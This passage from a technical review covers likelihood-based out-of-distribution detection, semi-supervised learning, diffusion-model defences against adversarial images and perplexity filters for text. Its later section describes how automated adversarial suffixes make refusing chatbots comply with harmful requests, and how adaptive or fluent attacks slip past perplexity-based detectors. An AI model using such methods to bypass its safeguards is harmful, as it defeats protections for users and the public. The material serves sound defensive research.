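### JEM as a detector

Grathwohl and colleagues compared several scores from models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind of unfamiliar image.

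| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, gradient of the log-density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

JEM's likelihood no longer ranked SVHN's house numbers above photographs. Most of this improvement probably didn't come from the labels, since an earlier energy-based model trained without them had already reached 0.63 on SVHN, and a Glow trained with them reached only 0.07. But JEM's likelihood was a worse detector than its class probabilities on all three datasets. The density may still have helped indirectly, because JEM's class probabilities detected faces much better than the ordinary classifier's.

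The last row scores an image by the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image, with a long gradient treated as suspicious. The researchers reason that an isolated peak outside the typical set should have steep sides. This argument fails for the standard Gaussian, where the gradient's length equals the distance from the centre, so the score would accept the centre even though it lies outside the typical set. The good results for JEM therefore need another explanation.

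### How the researchers attacked JEM

JEM can also purify an image before classifying it, by running a few sampling steps from the image itself. Grathwohl and colleagues tested it with 0, 1 and 10 steps. They let the attacker differentiate through the purification, which avoided the main mistake in PixelDefend's evaluation. Because the steps are random, the classifier under attack averaged its log-probabilities over five runs. They ran PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random starts to search for the smallest successful change to each image under the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms.

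They also ran the boundary attack and another gradient-free attack. Both did worse than PGD, which indicates that gradients through the sampler helped the attacker. The attacks took so much computation that the researchers tried them on only 300 images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of almost 6 points.

JEM was considerably more robust than the ordinary classifier even without purification, and more purification steps made it more robust. At many perturbation sizes it was still less robust than adversarially trained networks, but those networks had trained against the norm used in the attack, whereas the same JEM was tested against both norms. None of the attacks had to keep p(x) high, so the experiments don't test JEM as a detector against an adaptive attacker.

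### Discriminative methods on the same benchmarks

The gains reported for semi-supervised methods depend heavily on the baseline. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) reimplemented several discriminative methods with the same network in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They used 1,000 trials to tune each method and another 1,000 to tune a baseline trained on labeled data alone. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, an earlier paper had reported that the Π-model reduced the error from the baseline's 34.85% to 12.36%. In the reimplementation, the Π-model reduced it from 20.26% to 16.37%.

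Oliver and colleagues found that other ways of coping with few labels worked just as well. A larger network with stronger regularisation had an error of 13.4% without unlabelled images. Training first on labelled ImageNet photographs and then on the 4,000 labels gave 12.09%, better than every semi-supervised method they tested. When the task was to distinguish six kinds of animal, some methods did worse with unlabelled images from other classes than with no unlabelled images.

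They also criticised large validation sets of the kind that Izmailov and colleagues later used. They calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples, and many of the differences between methods were one percentage point or less.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, then improved accuracy sharply with a simple method. FixMatch shifts or flips an unlabelled image slightly and asks the classifier for a label. If the highest class probability is at least 95%, it treats that label as correct and trains the classifier to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. Otherwise it ignores the image for the time being. The loss for an unlabelled image u is

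$$\mathbb{1}\left[\max_y p(y|u_{\text{weak}}) \ge 0.95\right]\cdot\left(-\log p(\hat y|u_{\text{strong}})\right)$$

where ŷ is the predicted label for the weakly altered copy. The next table compares accuracies in percent. The first three rows come from Oliver and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned network, labels only | 79.7 | 87.2 |
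| Π-model | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| FlowGMM with consistency loss | 80.9 | 86.4 |
| FixMatch | 95.7 | 97.7 |

FlowGMM trained with unlabelled images was therefore about as accurate as a well-tuned network trained without any. The architectures and tuning differ, so small gaps mean little, but the gap to FixMatch is too large to dismiss for that reason. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, four per class, FixMatch averaged 88.6% accuracy, about the same as FlowGMM with labels for the whole training set. FixMatch's accuracy varied considerably with the choice of those 40 images.

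FixMatch succeeds at semi-supervised learning without a density model, by training a classifier on heavily distorted images. Sohn and colleagues note that these images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution, and that earlier work had found this beneficial. The classifier learns from the distortions which changes don't affect the label. The likelihood doesn't provide this information, because a density model has to represent a cat's background as accurately as the cat.

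### Generative models and scarce labels since then

*DoubleMatch* (2022) states that methods combining consistency regularization with training on a model's own predicted labels had dominated semi-supervised learning for several years. More recent projects often use a generative model, but not for the likelihood of the input.

*DCS-ST for Classification of Breast Cancer Histopathology Images with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses labels for 5% of its images. A diffusion process adds noise to the unlabelled images and removes it to stabilise the features, and the classifier then trains on its own predictions above 90% confidence. The method is close to FixMatch, and diffusion only assists the classifier's training. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) derives an object segmentation model from a diffusion model without using labels, then fine-tunes it. With 5,000 labelled images, it matched a reference model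 trained on 100,000. The diffusion model provides a good starting point for fine-tuning, much as M1 provided features for a separate classifier.

Other researchers aim to generate data. In *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) give every unlabelled example the same dummy label and train one diffusion model on all the data. They prove that with enough unlabelled examples, the distribution of generated samples approaches the true one faster, in total variation distance, than with labelled examples alone. Their experiments show better generation on images and tables, which does not imply better classification.

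Likelihood-based methods are no longer competitive on standard image benchmarks for learning a classifier from few labels. JEM remains useful for research on how generative and discriminative objectives interact. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses it to study a single network trained with both, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) considers it alongside adversarial training to try to balance accuracy, robustness and generation.

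The prospects are better for data without obvious distortions, but the evidence is limited. FlowGMM was tested on text embeddings and tabular physics data in 2019, against the methods of that time. *GC-Flow* (2023) reuses its latent mixture in a flow for clustering data on graphs. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023) uses JEM's split objective to train a classifier and a density together for particle physics.

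Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, replaced JEM's sampler with a generator network. They report the same performance with faster and more stable training, which let them apply JEM to semi-supervised classification of tabular data. But *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) says JEM's abilities on tables are still unknown, because researchers have tested it almost only on images. A fair test would compare these models with current tabular classifiers and use no more labels for tuning than a user with few labels would have.

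## Diffusion models as classifiers, purifiers and detectors of adversarial images

Purification with PixelDefend failed once attackers could work around its missing gradients, and classifiers that compare one likelihood per class were robust mainly on digits. Researchers revived both ideas with diffusion models, which represent photographs much better than the autoencoders and early flows did. They started with purification, and its weaknesses led to the most successful likelihood-based classifier so far.

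### Purification by adding and removing noise

PixelDefend searched for a more likely image close to its input. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, first makes the input noisier:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

Here x_a is the attacked image and ε is Gaussian noise. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t* goes from 0 to 1. A diffusion model then runs its reverse process from t* back to 0, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defence needs no retraining for a new classifier or a new attack.

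The main choice is t*, which sets how much noise is added. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying what the image shows. According to *LightPure* (2024), purifiers need to add noise for only about 7.5% to 15% of the full diffusion process, depending on the dataset. *NADD* (2026) still describes this trade-off as a limit on robustness against stronger attacks.

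Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first says that the KL divergence between clean and attacked images shrinks as both receive more noise. The second bounds the distance between the clean image x and the purified image x̂, with high probability:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2$$

where δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound is smallest at γ = 0, when there is no purification at all and it equals the size of the perturbation. So it limits the damage that the added noise can do, but it doesn't show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

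The first theorem is also less reassuring than it seems. With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 of the 256 pixel levels. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8 levels each is negligible next to the noise in any one value, but it shifts the whole image by √3072 × 8/43, or about 10 standard deviations, along the direction of the perturbation. Someone who knew the pattern could still easily tell the attacked image from the clean one. Purification therefore works only if the denoising network is insensitive to the pattern, which the attacker chooses.

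### DiffPure under stronger attacks

A proper attack needs the gradient through all the denoising steps, but storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs only constant memory. The gradient is accurate if the solver's numerical error is small. They reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 5.44 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

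Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, repeated the test with exact gradients, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. They also averaged each gradient over ten random runs and used 200 iterations of PGD with a large step size. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53% at 8/255, and from 80.60% to 75.59% for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. In other tables in the same paper, DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 under attack ranges from about 41% to 54%, depending on the settings. The attack differed from the original one in several ways at once, so these numbers don't separate the effect of the exact gradients from that of the averaging.

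The attack could not make the diffusion model output an image of a different class, but enough of the perturbation survived purification to fool the classifier applied afterwards.

Other groups have also re-examined this kind of defence, including in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) cite the 2024 paper *DiffHammer* as further evidence that adaptive attacks can exploit the defence's reliance on randomness.

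### A class score from noise prediction

If the ordinary classifier is the weak point, one can try to do without it. Many diffusion models accept a class label as an extra input, so that the network ε_θ(x_t, t, y) predicts the noise in x_t on the assumption that the image belongs to class y. To classify an image x, one adds noise to it,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

runs the network once for each label, and measures how far each prediction is from the noise actually added. Averaging over noise levels gives a loss for each class:

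$$L_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\|^2\right]$$

The predicted class is the one with the lowest loss. If the losses are 41 for "cat", 43 for "dog" and much higher for every other class, the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

This is Bayes' rule with an ELBO in place of the likelihood. The noisy versions of x play the part of a variational autoencoder's hidden code, and the ELBO contains one KL divergence for each denoising step. Each compares the model's step with the correct one, which is known because x is known. Both steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so their divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and the means differ only through the error in the predicted noise. With suitable weights w_t, this gives

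$$\log p(x|y) \ge -L_y(x) + C$$

where C is a small constant that the derivation neglects. If the classes are equally common, p(y|x) is then approximately proportional to exp(−L_y(x)).

Chen and colleagues derive this by assuming that the bound is tight, but an equal gap for every class would be enough. Unequal gaps can change the predicted class. If the bound in the example were 3 nats looser for "dog" than for "cat", the true likelihood would be higher for "dog". Some diffusion classifiers also set every w_t to 1, so their score is no longer the ELBO.

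### The robust diffusion classifier

Chen and colleagues first worked out how a perfect diffusion classifier would behave on a finite set of images. This classifier compares the input with weighted averages of the stored images of each class, and it had 100% robust accuracy in their tests. They take this as evidence that accurate density estimation makes classification robust. However, their perfect model has the lowest possible loss on the training and test images together, so it has in effect memorised the test images with their labels. An attack at 8/255 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, while two random CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 19 apart. The attacked image therefore normally remains closest to its own original, so the 100% accuracy is weak evidence of robustness on new images.

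The real diffusion classifier was only 35.94% accurate under the same attack. Its loss on adversarial images was far higher than the perfect model's, which could mean that its densities were wrong there or that the ELBO was loose. The researchers' remedy, like PixelDefend's, is to move each image to a more likely one nearby before classifying it. Because the true label is unknown, they reduce the diffusion loss computed without a label, which raises a lower bound on log p(x). The algorithm takes five gradient steps, each with one random noise level, and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The complete system, the robust diffusion classifier (RDC), takes these steps and then compares the class losses.

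The table gives accuracy in percent on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column shows accuracy under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Both adversarially trained networks also learned from images generated by a diffusion model.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
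| Adversarial training against ℓ₂ | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

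At 8/255, RDC leads adversarial training by 4.8 points, but with 512 images each accuracy figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points. Its advantage is clearer against attacks that the other networks were not trained on. The StAdv results need some caution because the diffusion classifier's accuracy is exactly the same with and without the attack, so either the classifier is immune to StAdv's spatial shifts or the attack wasn't working properly.

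On 128 images from CIFAR-100, RDC reached 53.12% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network and 7.81% for DiffPure. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, RDC beat adversarial training by only 1.8 percentage points.

RDC is slow compared with an adversarially trained network, which takes about 0.01 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. A diffusion classifier normally runs its network once for every class and noise level, which took 9.76 seconds per image on one graphics card. Chen and colleagues reduced the time for the whole system to 1.43 seconds by changing the last layer so that one pass predicts the noise for all ten classes.

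With ordinary diffusion training, the faster network classified only 60% of images correctly, even though its training and validation losses and the quality of its generated images almost matched those of the standard network. Fetaya and colleagues had met the same problem with flows. Training the faster network to copy the standard network's predictions for every class solved the problem. When it was trained as an ordinary classifier instead, its accuracy was 82.48% on clean images and 0% under attack.

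### How the designers attacked RDC

Differentiating through the likelihood maximisation requires second derivatives. To avoid them, the main evaluation ran AutoAttack with gradients computed as if this stage left the image unchanged. An attack using the same kind of approximation had broken PixelDefend. To check the approximation, Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients for a version with one maximisation step. Accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the approximation. The five-step version needed too much memory for this check.

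They also tried an attack that lowers the unlabelled loss while fooling the classifier, much as Uesato and colleagues had done with the PixelCNN. Maximisation might not change an adversarial image that is already likely. RDC kept 77.54% accuracy, so this attack was slightly less effective than the main one. However, their formula uses the class probability of the image before maximisation, so the attack doesn't optimise the output of the complete system. Another attack, which imitates the class scores of a clean image from a different class, left RDC with 90.04% accuracy. That is higher than its accuracy on clean images, so the attack evidently failed.

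A further concern is that accuracy can depend on randomness in the maximisation steps. When each step averaged over all noise levels instead of picking one at random, the accuracy of the version with an ordinary classifier fell from 71.68% to 2.34%, although the two methods follow the same gradient on average. The researchers suggest that random steps smooth out the irregularities that adversarial examples exploit. They argue that the randomness doesn't merely hide the gradient, since gradients from repeated runs had a cosine similarity of about 98%, and averaging up to ten of them didn't help the attacker. RDC depended less on the random steps. Its slower form, without the shared last layer, had 80.07% accuracy with them and 73.24% without.

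These tests are much more thorough than PixelDefend's were, but the people who designed the defence also chose and ran all of them.

### A certificate for a related classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) derived certificates for diffusion classifiers in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. A certificate is a guaranteed distance within which no attack can change the label, like the one Schott and colleagues calculated for digits.

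The first proof uses the noise that the classifier adds. Moving an image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so averages over them change slowly. This limits how fast the class probabilities can change, however irregular the network is. Dividing the gap between the two highest probabilities by that maximum rate gives a radius within which the predicted class can't change. The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 0.39 in Euclidean distance, and in practice it averaged 0.156.

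The proof may also help explain why the score-based generative classifier in the earlier table had no robustness at all. That classifier computes its likelihood by integration, without averaging over noisy copies, whereas the diffusion classifier averages over noise but has only a bound on the likelihood. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways too, but it is consistent with noise contributing more to robustness than an accurate likelihood does.

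For larger radii, the researchers turned to randomised smoothing. One adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's, the label is safe within

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a Gaussian. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is 0.58. The shares come from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

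Smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images. The 2024 paper builds one from an existing diffusion model by starting the ELBO at the noisy image's noise level instead of at the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 91.2% accurate on clean images and had certified accuracies of 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The previous best results were 4 to 6 points lower. Reusing the same noise for all classes and discarding unlikely classes early cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

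The certificate covers a different classifier, one without likelihood maximisation, and much smaller changes to the image, so it doesn't apply to RDC's 75.67%. If the attacker changes every value equally, a radius of 0.75 allows only about 3.4 of the 255 steps per value, while the standard test allows 8.

### Detection from averaged scores

In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues also briefly tested the diffusion model's likelihood as a detector. Both the ELBO and the exact likelihood could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from copies with noise or blur, but did poorly on copies with simulated fog or frost.

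Shuhai Zhang and others proposed a different detector for adversarial images in 2023. It uses the score, the gradient of the log-density, averaged over several noise levels. For an ideal denoiser that turns x_t into x̂(x_t), averaging the score over the noise at one level gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\right] = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\hat{x}(x_t)] - x\right)$$

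The averaged score points from the image towards the average result of denoising it. If the network consistently removes part of an adversarial pattern, the averaged score shows this, whereas a single noisy copy might hide it. Using several noise levels avoids having to guess which one reveals the pattern best. The detector compares the averaged score with those of clean images.

The detector consists of ordinary network evaluations, so it has usable gradients. An adaptive attacker could therefore add a term to the objective that keeps the averaged score looking normal. Tramèr's reduction provides another check. A detector that was robust on more than 92% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier that is more accurate at 4/255 than the best network Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 is at 2/255, where it classifies 91.7% of images correctly.

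### Faster generative classifiers and borrowed features

Because diffusion classifiers need so much computation, researchers have returned to autoregressive models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a model that represents an image as a series of token grids, from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. One pass through the network gives the image's likelihood under a given class. The five coarsest grids contain 55 of the 680 tokens but are enough to rule out most classes, so the full calculation is needed only for the rest. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy was less than 1% below that of a diffusion classifier, and it used 89 times less computation.

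However, the likelihood was not very stable. Slight noise in the features changed 69% of the tokens even though the picture looked almost the same, so the researchers average over several noisy versions. They also didn't find the robustness to shifts in the data that others had reported for diffusion classifiers, so the gain in speed may not help in defending against attacks.

Another approach that needs little computation uses the features a diffusion model has learned instead of its likelihood. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, add noise to an image, extract features from a frozen diffusion model, and train only a small classifier on them. One version had 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 33.4% under APGD, a gradient attack that AutoAttack normally includes. A combined attack should be at least as strong as its parts, so the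 result was a sign that randomness was interfering with the test. When Huang and colleagues averaged the gradients over the random noise, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. Yagoda and colleagues had acknowledged that their method was less robust than the best adversarial training.

### Comparison with adversarial training

RobustBench, the usual leaderboard, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of compute. DiffPure uses randomness and RDC uses both, so the only comparisons between diffusion defences and adversarial training come from individual papers.

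Meanwhile, diffusion models have made adversarial training itself much stronger. The standard recipe trains a diffusion model on the same training images, generates millions of new ones, and uses them in adversarial training. Huang and colleagues add a second contribution from the diffusion model. While the classifier trains on attacked images, an extra loss rewards features that resemble those of the frozen diffusion network:

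$$\text{loss} = \text{adversarial training loss} - \lambda\,\cos\left(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\, h_{\text{diffusion}}\right)$$

The vectors h are the features, and g is a small network that maps between them. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy rises down each column, but only part of the rise comes from the generated images, because the networks also differ between rows.

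| Network | Generated images | Without feature loss | With feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.03 |

The gains from the feature loss are small but consistent, and accuracy on clean images also rose. To test whether features from any network trained on noisy images would help, the researchers used features from one trained to classify such images. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy was then 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any feature loss. Learning to remove noise therefore appears to produce more useful features than learning to classify noisy images. Neither use of the diffusion model involves computing a likelihood. The diffusion model is not used at test time, so classification is as fast as with any other network.

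On the usual CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, RDC is now about as accurate as the best adversarially trained model, with 75.67% against the 75.28% that Bunzel reports. The adversarially trained model is more accurate on clean images, at 93.6% against 89.85%. RDC does better on changes outside the training budget. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, its accuracy is 82.03%, compared with 73.68% for Huang and colleagues' best network. A diffusion classifier is therefore most attractive when the type of attack is unknown and a second or more per image is acceptable.

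## Perplexity filters for adversarial text

A language model is autoregressive, like PixelCNN, but it predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels. Researchers have used its likelihood to flag text optimised to manipulate a chatbot, and to recognise text unlike the training data.

### Perplexity of a short string

For text, researchers usually report the likelihood as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

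$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t|x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the number of bits per token, the counterpart of bits per dimension for images. Suppose a model gives the four words of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10,000^(1/4) = 10. A model that gave ten words equal probability at each step would have the same perplexity.

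Adding four unrelated tokens, each with a probability of 0.00001, lowers the product to 10⁻²⁴ and raises the perplexity of the eight tokens to 1,000. If the same four tokens followed 96 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, however, the perplexity of the whole text would rise only to about 14.5. A filter can therefore apply a threshold to the perplexity of either the whole text or each short window of it. A window containing just the four unrelated tokens has a perplexity of 100,000. With short windows, though, a single rare name may get an ordinary text flagged.

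### Machine-made strings and the length of a prompt

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated method that searches for a string that, when added to such a request, makes the chatbot comply. The search selects tokens for their effect on the reply, not readability, so the string is usually gibberish with very high perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They compared 1,407 prompts they generated with Zou and colleagues' program to about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The few below 200 still contained the program's starting string of exclamation marks, which doesn't work as an attack.

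Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas attacks are long because they contain a complete request plus the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. They compared it with simple thresholds using the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and gives more weight to recall.

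| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

These scores give estimates of the thresholds' false positive rates, which the paper doesn't list. Of roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, the threshold of 400 flagged about 1% and the threshold of 1,000 flagged about 0.2%. The classifier flagged one or two at most.

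These low rates depend on the choice of prompts. Most of the prompts came from collections of written instructions and reading passages, and only 4% came from people's conversations with GPT-4. Conversations contain many replies such as "yes" or "continue". GPT-2 couldn't score some of these because they were a single token, with no earlier token to predict it from. Alon and Kamfonas write that they would have preferred data closer to real use.

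The classifier missed 4 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but it missed all 23 that people had written. The human-written prompts are readable, and their perplexity is similar to that of ordinary text.

### False alarms on everyday instructions

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters on five chatbots, each of which computed the perplexity of its own prompts. One filter scored the whole prompt, and the other scored windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests without added adversarial strings. The whole-prompt filter caught every attack on four chatbots and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught every attack on all five.

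Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on the chatbot. The researchers considered this too many prompts to reject, but suggested that a system could pass flagged prompts to another defence.

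Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and tried to keep perplexity low. With the search method available at the time, the attack quickly lost its effect as the attacker put more weight on low perplexity. At the highest weight they considered usable, only 20% of attacks passed the windowed filter. By contrast, an adaptive attacker completely defeated the PixelCNN threshold. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens, and left open whether better search methods would change the result.

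### Code, rare languages and typing errors

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short prompts that contained programming code, mathematics, misspelled English, unusual symbols or languages other than English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds web addresses to this list. The high perplexity of other languages is partly due to the model that computes the score. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes GPT-2 as heavily English-centric, with weaker and less stable probability estimates for other languages. A filter based on GPT-2 could therefore flag people for the language they write in.

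In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding one letter to a sentence raises its GPT-2 perplexity far more than reversing its meaning does. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad" has 237. "This film is goodd" has 1,045, which is above Alon and Kamfonas's best threshold.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show the same two weaknesses. The Gemini report found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. Such filters generally miss fluent attacks. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter handled 88% of ordinary prompts correctly, compared with 98% for LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text.

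Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, deliberately made the test hard. They collected 1,012 prompts from five kinds of automated attack, some designed to stay fluent, and chose 1,012 ordinary prompts whose perplexities were distributed similarly to those of the fluent attacks. On six chatbots, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, which means it couldn't distinguish the attacks from ordinary prompts that were equally improbable. The choice of prompts guarantees a result near 0.5, so it doesn't show how the filter would perform on typical traffic. The best windowed filter for each chatbot had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91.

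The researchers' own detector looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each position t, it computes the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, which measures how uncertain the model is. It subtracts the median entropy over the developer's fixed instructions at the start of the conversation, and divides by a measure of spread. The result Z_t feeds a running total that can't fall below zero:

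$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t\right)$$

In ordinary text, Z_t should fluctuate around zero, so the running total W_t keeps returning to zero. If an added string raises Z_t by 0.5 on average, W_t grows by about 10 over 20 tokens, even if no single token stands out. The detector raises an alarm when W_t crosses a threshold.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. It matched or beat the best windowed filter on five chatbots and did slightly worse on the sixth. Most of the improvement came from the running total rather than from the use of entropy. On the one chatbot where the researchers compared the two signals, a running total of negative log-likelihoods did better, at 0.918 against 0.878. The likelihood therefore still held useful information, some of which was lost by averaging over the prompt or a fixed window.

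False positives remain a problem. The published figures imply that on LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold that best balances missed attacks against false alarms, the new detector flagged about a fifth of the ordinary prompts and the best windowed filter about two fifths. These prompts were unusually difficult, but both rates are far too high for a system that rejects whatever it flags.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used their detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, which takes about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to one version of LLaMA Guard without worsening overall detection. They acknowledge that attackers might adapt to the detector, and the attacks in their benchmark were not designed to evade it.

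### New topics and new styles

A classifier of news articles or customer requests should also recognise text that it wasn't trained to handle. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways text can be unfamiliar. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, for example when an article belongs to a new topic. A background shift changes the style or subject matter but not the task, as when a classifier of film reviews receives restaurant reviews.

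They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the familiar text and used its perplexity as one score. The other score was the highest class probability from a classifier of similar size. The table gives the AUROC for some of their tests. In the last two rows, the classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
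| Encyclopedia entries, four classes | Entries from ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | Reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs with a phrase added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity did worse than the classifier on new topics and classes, and it barely detected reviews with a reversed opinion. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few words that change the meaning have little effect on it. But it did better than the classifier on 11 of 12 changes of domain.

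Detecting a change of domain isn't always useful. The classifier trained on short reviews of films was 93.8% accurate on them and 94.4% accurate on reviews of businesses, yet a perplexity detector would have rejected most of the business reviews.

### Repetition and plain images

The last two rows of the table show a reversal like the one in images. In one test, the researchers appended the phrase "and true is true" five times to the first sentence. In the other, the second sentence repeats most of the first. The language model assigned both kinds of text higher likelihood than its familiar text, so a detector that rejects high-perplexity text would do much worse than guessing.

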